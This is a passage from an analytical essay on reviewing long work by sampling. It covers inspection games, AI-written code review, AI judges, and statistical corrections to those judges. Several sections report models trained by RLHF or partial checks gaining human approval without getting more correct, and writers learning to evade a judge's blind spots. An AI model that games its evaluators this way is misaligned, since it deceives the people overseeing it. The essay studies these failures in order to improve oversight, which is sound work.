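A more basic difficulty is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Smart Bear measured *defect density*, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines, and treated a lower density as a sign of less effective review. But reviewers may have gone quickly through some code because it was simple and had few defects to find. Low density was also ambiguous in the reviews, about 15% of the total, where the author had annotated the code beforehand. Reviewers found hardly any defects in that code, either because the authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes or because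 the notes had made reviewers less careful. Smart Bear read 300 of those reviews and concluded that the authors had corrected their mistakes. It reports no similar check for the fast reviews.

It is still very likely that people miss more when they read faster, but how much more is uncertain. The amount determines whether someone short of time should read everything.

### Four hours for 4,800 lines

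Suppose a programmer has four hours to review 4,800 lines of AI-written code. She can read a random quarter of the files at 300 lines an hour, or all of them at 1,200 lines an hour. The chance that she finds any particular local flaw is

chance of finding the flaw = share of the code read × catch rate

If her catch rate is 70% when she reads slowly, the slow reading finds 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5%, of the local flaws on average. The fast reading covers everything, so it finds more only if her catch rate at 1,200 lines an hour is above 17.5%. That rate may well be lower if Smart Bear is right that people barely look at code at that speed.

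The 70% assumption is generous, since Fregnan and colleagues' participants caught about half of the defects in five short files. If slow reading catches 48% of the flaws in the files it covers, fast reading would only have to find more than 12% of all the flaws to do better. But the programmer may know which files are risky. If the quarter she picks contains half of the flaws, slow reading at the 70% rate finds 35% of the total, and fast reading has to beat that.

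She could also choose a speed in between. The last two columns of the next table are based on an illustrative assumption that her catch rate falls in a straight line from 70% at 300 lines an hour to 10% at 1,200.

| Lines per hour | Share read in four hours | Catch rate needed to match slow reading | Assumed catch rate | Local flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | 70% | 70% | 17.5% |
| 600 | 50% | 35% | 50% | 25% |
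| 900 | 75% | 23% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 1,200 | 100% | 17.5% | 10% | 10% |

Under this assumption, she finds the most flaws by reading about half of the code at a moderate pace. More generally, doubling her speed helps as long as her catch rate falls by less than half. The best speed maximizes the flaws she finds per hour, and it doesn't depend on the length of the code unless she has time to read all of it at that speed.

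Sampling files works much less well for relational flaws, such as contradictions between two files. If she reads a random quarter of the files, she has only about a one-in-sixteen chance of reading both files in a given pair. Even if she notices 70% of the contradictions between files she has read, she finds only about 4% of all of them. A fast reading of everything would need to catch just over 4% to do better, a much lower threshold than for local flaws. She may not manage even that, because she has to remember a detail from one file when she reaches the other.

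### What a second reader adds

If two people read the same passage and each has a catch rate of c, the chance that at least one of them notices a flaw is

1 − (1 − c)²

provided that their misses are independent. With the 30% catch rate of the BMJ reviewers, two readers would find 51% of the errors, three would find 66% and five would find 83%.

But if part of the work is still unread, a second reader does more good there. After one reading with a catch rate of 70%, only 30% of the flaws in a passage are left to find. Suppose a colleague also has four hours for the 4,800 lines:

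| How the two readers spend their time | Local flaws found |
|---|---|
| Both read the same quarter slowly | 23% |
| Each reads a quarter picked independently at random | 32% |
| They read two different quarters slowly | 35% |
| Both read everything fast, with a catch rate of 17.5% | 32% |

If both readers have to read everything, they can start from opposite ends. Reviewers found the discount error 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% of the time when it was in the last. If both readers start at the top, the chance that at least one finds it is 85% in the first file but only 59% in the last. If they start at opposite ends, the chance is 75% in either place.

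Two readers of the same passage can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first reader found six of the second reader's ten, which suggests that she finds about 60% of flaws, so her 12 are probably about 60% of a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so they have probably both missed about four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish are in the next.

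The estimate is too optimistic when some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. Suppose a document has 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and each of two readers has a 50% chance of catching each obvious flaw and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. On average, each reader would find 30 flaws, including 13 that both found, so they would estimate a total of 69. Together they would have found 47 and would think 22 were left, when the real number was 53.

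## What changes when the writer can predict which part will be read

The estimates so far assume that the location of flaws doesn't depend on where anyone will look. But a writer who knows that the official always reads pages 1 to 30 can spend the last week of the project polishing those pages and neglect the other 270. The more the writer does this, the less the official can learn about the rest from those 30 pages. She doesn't have to announce which pages she reads, since anyone who has written for her before will know her habits.

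If the reader draws 30 pages at random after the report arrives, the writer cannot favour the pages she will read. The draw has to come after delivery, because a random list that the writer sees in advance is as predictable as pages 1 to 30.

### When skimping pays

Suppose a consultant is writing the report and can save A$50 on any page by not checking its sources. Skimping on a page does not pay when

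r × k × F > s

where r is the probability that the official reads the page, k is her catch rate, F is the penalty for each flawed page she finds (including the cost of putting it right) and s is the saving. With 30 random pages and a catch rate of 70%, the consultant has a 7% chance of getting caught on any given page, so the penalty has to exceed 50/0.07, or about A$714. If she always reads pages 1 to 30, a penalty of A$72 is enough to make the consultant careful on those pages, but no penalty of any size protects the other 270.

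The economist Edward Lazear used the same condition, without the catch rate, to ask whether a city should tell drivers where its police are waiting. (*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which the inspector may fail to catch an offender.) As Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, explains, secrecy is better only if the expected fine is high enough to deter people. The same is true of the official's report:

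| Penalty for each flawed page found | Careful pages if she always reads pages 1 to 30 | Careful pages if she reads 30 at random |
|---|---|---|
| A$50 | 0 | 0 |
| A$500 | 30 | 0 |
| A$1,000 | 30 | 300 |

At A$500, a random draw gives an expected penalty of only A$35 a page, so the consultant skimps everywhere. Lazear also considers a compromise, in which the inspector names part of the territory and samples within it. If the official announces that she will draw her 30 pages from a particular 200, each of those has a 15% chance of selection. The expected penalty rises to A$52.50, and the consultant takes care over all 200. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) similarly show that random crackdowns, or occasional periods of heavy surveillance, can be part of the best policing strategy, and they find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

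Checking random pages also gives the official a better idea of whether the report is good, even when it doesn't deter the consultant from skimping. If the consultant has skimped everywhere, 30 random pages will almost certainly reveal it, and the official can reject the report. If she announces that she will read pages 1 to 30, she will see 30 careful pages and may accept a report with 270 careless ones. Announcing makes most sense for pages she plans to read in full anyway, such as the main calculation.

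The calculation changes if the consultant owes a single refund however many bad pages the reader finds. The first page he skimps on raises his chance of having to pay by seven percentage points, but the hundredth adds almost nothing because the reader is by then nearly certain to find a bad page. A consultant who skimps at all therefore does best to skimp on every page, so the refund must exceed the total saving of 300 × A$50, or A$15,000, to deter him. The instalment of about A$97,600 that the Australian government asked Deloitte to return would be more than enough at these invented prices.

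### Inspection games

Game theorists call this kind of contest an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. If the official never checked, the consultant would skimp, but if the consultant were always careful, the official would waste time by checking. In equilibrium both act partly at random, so neither is fully predictable.

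The official can do better by committing publicly to a random schedule. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) credits this idea to Michael Maschler's 1966 work and extends it to repeated violations. Once the inspector commits, the other party obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then breaks them. The official should therefore announce how likely she is to check a page but keep secret which pages she will check.

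The second half of the result is a warning about work that arrives in instalments. Suppose the consultant delivers three chapters, one a month, and the official has time to check only one. The consultant gains 1 unit by skimping on a chapter she doesn't check and loses 3 by skimping on one she does. By von Stengel's formula, she should check Chapter 1 with probability 1/6. If she doesn't check it, she should check Chapter 2 with probability 1/5, and if she checks neither, she should check Chapter 3. The consultant then has no reason to skimp until she uses her check. But there is a one-in-three chance that she uses it on one of the first two chapters, which leaves the consultant free to skimp on the rest.

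If she waits for all three chapters and then draws one at random, the consultant who skimps on a single chapter gains 1 unit two times in three and loses 3 units otherwise, for an average loss of a third of a unit. Skimping on two or three chapters also loses on average, so the consultant does best to be careful throughout.

### Polluters and hospitals

Some US air-quality monitors take readings only once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. Air quality was significantly worse on those days, because pollution fell briefly when the monitors were on. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

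The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general published a similar analysis in September 2025. According to Oil and Gas Watch, sites that take readings every third day had about 9% more soot on the days without readings. The inspector general said the results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. Because the difference is only about 9%, readings on scheduled days are still quite informative about the days in between.

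*Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* cites a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. One possible reason is that a hospital cannot fix much in the weeks before an announced visit. The result may not apply to documents, because a consultant can easily polish 30 pages in that time.

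### Abstracts that disagree with their papers

Novelists polish the pages that agents will read, but it is hard to measure how much this misleads agents. Research papers provide better evidence, because the abstract is the most widely read part and anyone can compare it with the body.

Pitkin and colleagues (1999), in *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles*, checked 44 articles from each of six medical journals. They counted an abstract as deficient if it contained data that disagreed with the article's body or did not appear there. The share of deficient abstracts ranged from 18% to 68% across the journals.

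A more recent comparison found lower rates for some kinds of mismatch. Kamel and El-Sobky (2023), in *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, read 55 papers on children's orthopaedics from 2018 to 2022. The numbers describing patients or their disease differed between abstract and body in 11%, and the results did not fully justify the abstract's conclusions in 18% of the 51 papers where the question applied. The paper also reports inconsistencies in up to 71% of papers, but these are omissions from the abstract, which are unavoidable in a short summary.

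*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) reports a median inconsistency rate of 39% across 17 studies. That figure is too high for our purpose because 11 of the studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later, and the research may have changed in between. One of the other six studies examined 400 psychology articles and found that 13% had deficient abstracts.

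Most of these mismatches probably come from carelessness, since nobody gains by misstating the number of patients, but writers can gain by exaggerating. One study in the 2017 review covered 72 trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and found that 58% of the abstracts put a favourable spin on it in their conclusions. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where researchers usually explain their doubts. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study of over 500 preprints in which revising only the presentation raised AI reviewers' scores.

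### Training on part of the text

A model can adapt to a predictable reader without knowing that the reader exists. Suppose a trainer wants to reward a model for the average quality, Q, of the 300 pages in each report it writes, and q₁ to q₃₀₀ are the qualities of the individual pages. If the trainer reads only the opening,

reward = (q₁ + … + q₃₀) / 30

Page 200 does not appear in this formula, so the reward is the same whether that page is good or bad. The model may still improve on page 200, because habits it learns on page 10 can carry over. But if the two pages come to differ in quality, the reward does not correct the difference.

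If the trainer draws 30 pages at random instead, each page enters the average with a probability of 30/300, so

expected reward = (1/30) × (30/300) × (q₁ + … + q₃₀₀) = Q

The reward is now right on average, but noisier. If page quality within a report has a standard deviation of 2 points, the reward for a single report will typically be off by about 0.35 points.

Random pages work much less well for contradictions. If the trainer subtracts P points for each flaw found, the expected penalty for a local flaw on one page is 0.1P. A contradiction between two pages costs the model something only when both are in the draw:

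expected penalty = P × (30/300) × (29/299) ≈ 0.0097P

Training therefore discourages a local flaw about ten times as strongly as an equally harmful contradiction. The trainer could correct this by multiplying the penalty for contradictions by 103. The penalty would then be right on average, but about 102 out of every 103 contradictions would go unpunished and the remaining one would receive 103 times the usual penalty, so the training signal would be very noisy.

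Reading some reports in full is a better solution. Suppose the trainer again has 100 reports and time to read 3,000 pages, each report contains one local flaw and one contradiction, and average quality varies between reports with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| | 30 random pages of all 100 reports | All pages of 10 random reports |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in estimating the model's average quality | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
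| Local flaws within the pages read | 10 | 10 |
| Contradictions with both halves in the pages read | 1 | 10 |

For the same amount of reading, full reports give the trainer ten times as many chances to punish a contradiction, but a rougher estimate of average quality. A trainer who cares about both could split the time between the two methods.

### Higher approval without better answers

The best-known experiment on this danger is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another wrote short programs. People judged whether the models' outputs were correct before and after training, with three minutes for each answer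 and ten for each program.

These people did not supply the training reward. For the questions, it came from a *reward model*, a program trained to imitate human ratings. Wen and colleagues tried one trained on ratings for this task and one trained on general preferences about chatbot answers. For the programs, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

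| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

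Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The programming task closely resembles a reward based on a fixed opening, because the same two easy tests always determined the reward for a given problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The question-answering results have not held up well. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was given no passage, so it could not have identified a right answer either.

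Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and using a newer model as the writer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human judgments or retrain a model on the programming task. They found milder cuts in that task and would be somewhat surprised if those cuts explained most of the effect there.

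In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. That fairly describes many readers, including the official. It is a weaker reason for cutting the text the writer sees, because an AI system writing a report normally has its sources. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though it does illustrate what can happen when neither the writer nor the judge can see the evidence.

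Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry and say that models trained on user feedback have misled people in practice. Training debaters with a weak AI judge had a similar effect.

### What counts as a penalty for a model

Random checks deter a consultant who can foresee having to refund a fee and wants to avoid it. A language model has no fee to lose, so it is unclear what F means in its case.

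During training, F is the reward the model loses when a reader finds a flaw, and s is the reward it gains by skimping, for example because the trainer also rewards outputs that are short or take little compute. If r × k × F is greater than s, careful reports score higher on average, and training makes them more common even if the model foresees nothing. If skimping gains the model nothing, even a small penalty favors careful reports, although progress is slow when checks are rare. No penalty will remove a flaw that the model cannot avoid.

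After training, rejecting a report does not change the model unless someone uses the rejection to train it further. The penalty falls on people, such as the developer who loses a customer or the consultancy that has to refund its fee, and they may respond by checking the work more carefully. The official could also tell the AI system that she will check 30 random pages, but she shouldn't rely on that unless tests have shown that it makes the system more careful.

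The official's random sample is still informative if it deters nobody, because her chance of drawing a flawed page does not depend on why the flaw is there. But an AI system can replace a rejected report in minutes and loses nothing by trying again, whereas a consultant would lose money on every rejection. Even if the official notices every flaw she reads, a report with ten flawed pages has a 34% chance of passing a check of 30 random pages. If the system answers each rejection with a new draft that is just as bad, the chance that one of the first three drafts will pass is 71%. She should keep count of the drafts she has rejected and read many more than 30 pages of the third.

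## Whether AI readers can cover what people leave unread

The official reads only 30 pages because she has only an hour. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades or checks work, could read all 300 in minutes, and she could spend her hour checking a random sample of its verdicts. A writer would then gain less by neglecting the pages she is unlikely to open.

Some AI researchers already work roughly this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote in 2026 that there was "really no choice" but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. Roon thought people had still been reading the code only a generation or so of models earlier.

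### Who reviews the code now

The most detailed account of this shift, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), follows 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged (added to the codebase). By April 2026, when the study period ended, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

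Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

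The percentages understate the change because the volume also grew, to about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the percentages apply to the same dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Public projects show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments that people left per thousand lines they reviewed in AI-related code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the rate fell to 36% of its starting level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code submissions grew to about 2.8 times their earlier volume. Multiplying the change in comment rate by the change in code volume suggests that people wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly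 more, but spread them over far more lines. The median reviewer at He and colleagues' company likewise continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

Trust in AI code does not seem to have made reviewers less careful. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61% said they require more evidence to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers may be trying to check AI code more carefully with less time for each change.

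*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, so people reviewed about 16% of the total. That share may be low because many of these projects rarely review anything. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed 30% of the former and 31% of the latter. About a quarter of people's comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones.

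Human review may have recovered in some places. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at merged pull requests in another public collection. In mid-2025, over 50% of the agent-written ones had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the steady rate for human-written ones, about 14%. However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Independent review of AI code looks better or worse than review of human code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

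### What a flat revert rate can show

If the company's AI reviewers were much worse than the people they replaced, programmers should have had to undo more bad changes. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reverting an earlier change fell slightly instead. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage.

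The flat rate is partly due to dilution. AI use increased reverts per developer by an estimated 40% and all pull requests by an estimated 80%, so reverts fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests.

The rate also combines three quantities:

share reverted = share with a defect × share of defects that pass review × share of those that someone soon notices and undoes

Different combinations can produce the same revert rate, as these invented figures show.

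| | Changes with a defect | Defects that pass review | Of those, soon undone | Reverted | Defective changes left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| Better code, useless review | 5% | 100% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| Weaker review, subtler defects | 10% | 80% | 25% | 2% | 6% |

In the second row the AI reviewers catch nothing, but the code is good enough that this does no harm. In the third, the company accumulates twice as many hidden defects per change as before. A defect that causes a crash on the first day gets the change reverted, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

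Another, less worrying explanation is that human reviewers may have been missing half the defects, as in the experiment with five short files, so an AI reviewer would not need to be very good to match them. The company could find out by having skilled programmers carefully review a random sample of the changes that only AI had approved. If they found no serious defects in 300 changes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such changes had a serious defect they could detect.

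### How well AI judges read long work

In 2023, AI judges of long-document summaries often agreed more closely with people when they read less of the source. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores for such summaries with people's scores. For summaries of stories, the correlation was 0.51 when GPT-4 received the source story and 0.85 when it received only the sentences most relevant to the summary. For the factual consistency of summaries of government reports, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.62.

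Those gains are somewhat inflated, because the higher numbers come from the best of many ways of choosing the sentences. GPT-4 could also take in only about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), less than the average length of the government reports, so the researchers had to cut the longest sources. Current models can take in far longer documents. Giving GPT-4 the beginning of the source consistently worked less well than choosing relevant sentences from throughout it, which is still relevant to anyone who judges a document by its opening pages.

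A model that can take in a whole document may still not check all of it. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu had models mark errors in translations, given as short segments, whole documents or groups of five documents. The models marked far fewer errors when they received more text at once, though even the groups averaged only about 2,700 tokens, or a few pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of errors for a document averaged about 300 tokens when it judged the document whole and about 1,000 when it judged the same document in segments. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models have learned to give answers of a normal chat length, which is too short for a long list of errors.

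Domhan and Zhu largely solved the problem by giving the model the full document each time but asking it to judge only one sentence, then repeating this for every sentence. When DeepSeek-V3 judged groups of five documents this way, it ranked 87% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as people did, up from 73%. The job took 156 minutes instead of 46, which is still little time compared with human reading.

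The official could copy this by having an AI judge assess her report one page at a time, with the other 299 pages provided as context. She would need a separate check for omissions, since a missing chapter has no page for the judge to assess. Domhan and Zhu's method has the same problem with missing sentences, and their tests did not cover contradictions between distant passages.

Software provides a harder test of distant passages. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered each codebase in five ways so that it no longer did what its documentation described. For example, one program was supposed to count only exact matches as correct, but the altered version also accepted answers with a similar meaning. Every alteration passed the project's existing tests, so a model had to compare the documentation with the code to notice it.

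Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on three measures of how well they identified and located the alterations. The best scores from direct reading were 0.51, 0.56 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The best scores rose to 0.61, 0.71 and 0.73 when an ordinary program first gathered related pieces of code and linked them to the documentation. Newer models may do better, but these results give reason to doubt that an AI judge with access to everything will notice everything.

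Some verdicts depend more on deciding what matters than on finding errors. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on such verdicts, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept only pairs on which the researchers were highly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

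With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. A test with more time and resources might raise both scores.

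A model that scores poorly on *TASTE* may still be good at other research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human experts on open-ended AI research problems with less than half their computing time. But a model that designs experiments can correct itself when it sees the results, while a judge choosing between two proposals gets no feedback.

### Testing every transaction

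Financial auditors face a similar choice when a company's records are electronic. Instead of sampling 60 invoices, an auditor can have software compare every invoice with an order and a delivery record. This removes sampling risk for that test, but non-sampling risk remains, since a forged invoice will still pass if an employee has also forged the order and the delivery record.

Complete testing can also create more work than it saves. Suppose software tests a million invoices and flags 2% of them. Investigating those 20,000 exceptions at five minutes each would take a person almost 1,700 hours. The auditor may have to sample them, and she still needs a way to know how many bad invoices passed. An official who uses an AI judge has both problems, and the AI is less predictable than a rule that matches invoices to orders.

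### Correcting the AI with a random sample

The official can combine the AI's complete reading, which may be wrong, with her own careful reading of 30 pages. Suppose the AI judge flags 24 of the 300 pages, or 8%. She then reads 30 random pages herself and finds four flawed, while the AI flagged two of the 30. The difference is two in 30, or 6.7 percentage points. She adds this to the AI's 8% and estimates that about 15% of the pages in the whole report are flawed.

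*Prediction-powered inference* estimates a report's error rate by taking the AI's average over all pages and adding the average human correction on a random sample of them. The estimate is right on average however bad the AI is, because the people checking the random pages measure the AI's errors as well as the report's. If the AI flagged nothing, the method would be the same as ordinary sampling.

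A more general version, called *control variates*, lets her decide how much weight, b, to give the AI:

estimate = her average on the sample + b × (AI's average on all pages − AI's average on the sample)

The part in brackets shows whether her sample was lucky. If the AI flagged 8% of all pages but only 3% of the ones she drew, she probably drew better pages than usual, so the formula raises her estimate. With b = 1 this is the same as the sum above. To find the best weight, write H for her verdict on a page and A for the AI's. The variance of the estimate is proportional to

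Var(H − bA) = Var(H) − 2b Cov(H, A) + b² Var(A)

The variance is smallest when b = Cov(H, A)/Var(A), which leaves Var(H) × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between her verdicts and the AI's. A strong correlation therefore reduces the variance greatly, and an AI whose verdicts are uncorrelated with hers does no harm if she gives them no weight.

Suppose 45 of the 300 pages are really flawed and she judges every page she reads correctly. The table gives the typical error in her estimate after she reads 30 random pages:

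| AI judge | Typical error with b = 1 | Typical error with the best b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Flags 24 pages at random | 7.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Flags 24 pages, 22 of them flawed | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Flags 45 pages, 42 of them flawed | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

The judge in the third row misses half the flawed pages, but using it makes her 30 pages as informative as about 47 without it. In practice she has to estimate the best weight from the same 30 pages, which adds some error.

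Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, tested control variates on translations that experts had already scored in full. They pretended to know only 5% to 50% of an expert's scores and estimated the average of them all. The available automatic scores correlated only weakly with the experts' scores, at about 0.3 to 0.5, so the gains were modest, as the formula would suggest. The average error fell by 8% for English–German and 15% for Chinese–English. Also spreading the sample evenly across documents brought the reductions to 14% and 23%.

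They also tried using the automatic scores to decide where the expert should look, by sampling more from documents whose scores seemed to vary most. This produced a larger error than plain random sampling, because the predictions of variation were poor and drew the expert's attention away from the other documents. An official who wants an accurate average should therefore be wary of letting a mediocre AI judge choose which pages she reads, but she can safely use its verdicts afterwards to adjust the result.

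The correction is valid only if she reaches her verdicts independently of the AI. People who see an AI's answer first tend to become more confident in it, even when it is wrong, so she should judge her 30 pages before seeing the AI's verdicts on them. Otherwise she will find fewer disagreements and correct too little.

A trainer could use the same method to learn a model's average quality over thousands of reports, but not to get a reliable reward for each one. The trainer might know that the AI judge scores reports half a point too high on average without knowing which reports it overrates.

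### Why the correction cannot find one rare flaw

Suppose the report's only serious flaw is an invented court judgment on page 212, and the AI judge flags nothing. If page 212 is among the official's 30 random pages and she notices the flaw, the correction is one in 30, which she would scale up to ten flawed pages in the whole report. Otherwise the correction is zero. If she catches every flaw she reads, her estimate is correct on average, at one flawed page, but nine times out of ten she would conclude that nothing was wrong.

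A comparison that finds no disagreements is weak evidence for the same reason. The judge in the last row of the table is wrong about six pages, and there is a 53% chance that none of them is among her 30. If so, she might think the AI had made no mistakes, but she could say with 95% confidence only that it was wrong on fewer than about one page in ten.

The AI judge can still be very useful for choosing which pages the reviewer reads in her search. Suppose it has a 60% chance of flagging the flaw on page 212 and also flags 23 sound pages. Reading all 24 takes her 48 minutes. If she recognises the flaw 70% of the time, she has a 42% chance of finding it, compared with 7% from reading 30 random pages. The flagged pages show her only the AI's false alarms, so to learn what it misses, she has to read pages it did not flag.

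She could spend the remaining 12 minutes on six unflagged pages, picked at random. She would learn almost nothing about one report from six pages, but if her department does this for 50 similar reports, it will have checked 300. If all of them are clean, fewer than about 1% of unflagged pages are likely to contain flaws she would recognise. That is a useful measure of the judge, though a 1% rate would still mean about three flawed pages in a 300-page report.

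Contradictions are different because an AI judge given the whole report can compare page 40 with page 260, while her random sample would almost never include both. When it reports a contradiction, she can check the two passages in a few minutes. Her department could measure how many it misses by reading a few reports in full or by planting contradictions, as Sun and colleagues did with code. If the AI judge found only six of ten planted contradictions, it would not be very reassuring if it found none in a new report. The planted contradictions would have to resemble those that AI systems write, or the result could be misleading.

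### Errors that the writer and the judge share

Planted errors may be too easy for an AI judge because a person chose them. The mistakes in an AI-written report are ones the writing model didn't detect, and a judge built on the same model, or trained on similar text, may miss them too.

Suppose the writer overlooks 10% of the mistakes in its drafts and corrects the rest, and the judge also misses 10% of mistakes in general. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the mistakes escape both. If each overlooks a share m of mistakes and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that escapes both is

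m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between their misses | Mistakes that escape both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the judge's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the writer's, the judge catches only 45% of the mistakes the writer left in, although it would catch 90% of an ordinary selection of mistakes. With a correlation of 1, it catches none. A second AI judge helps little if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first, and their agreement is then poor evidence that a report is sound.

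It is unclear here how large the correlation is in practice. Wu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on extracts, cite earlier findings that AI judges favour text written by models. That bias could raise the scores of AI-written reports even when the judge can see their faults, which is different from missing the same errors.

Checks that work differently from a language model, such as looking up each cited book in a library catalogue, are more likely to catch errors that both the writing model and the judging model miss. An invented title may look plausible to the judging model for the same reason the writing model produced it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that unless AI review is proven adequate, it cannot replace people who understand the work.

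The official can also find shared errors by reading random pages, if the errors are common and she can recognise them herself. She has to keep drawing new pages, though, because a developer may train the writer on the judge's scores. The writer can then learn to avoid the flaws the judge catches while keeping those it misses, so a correction measured on last year's reports could be too small for this year's, even if the judge has not changed.
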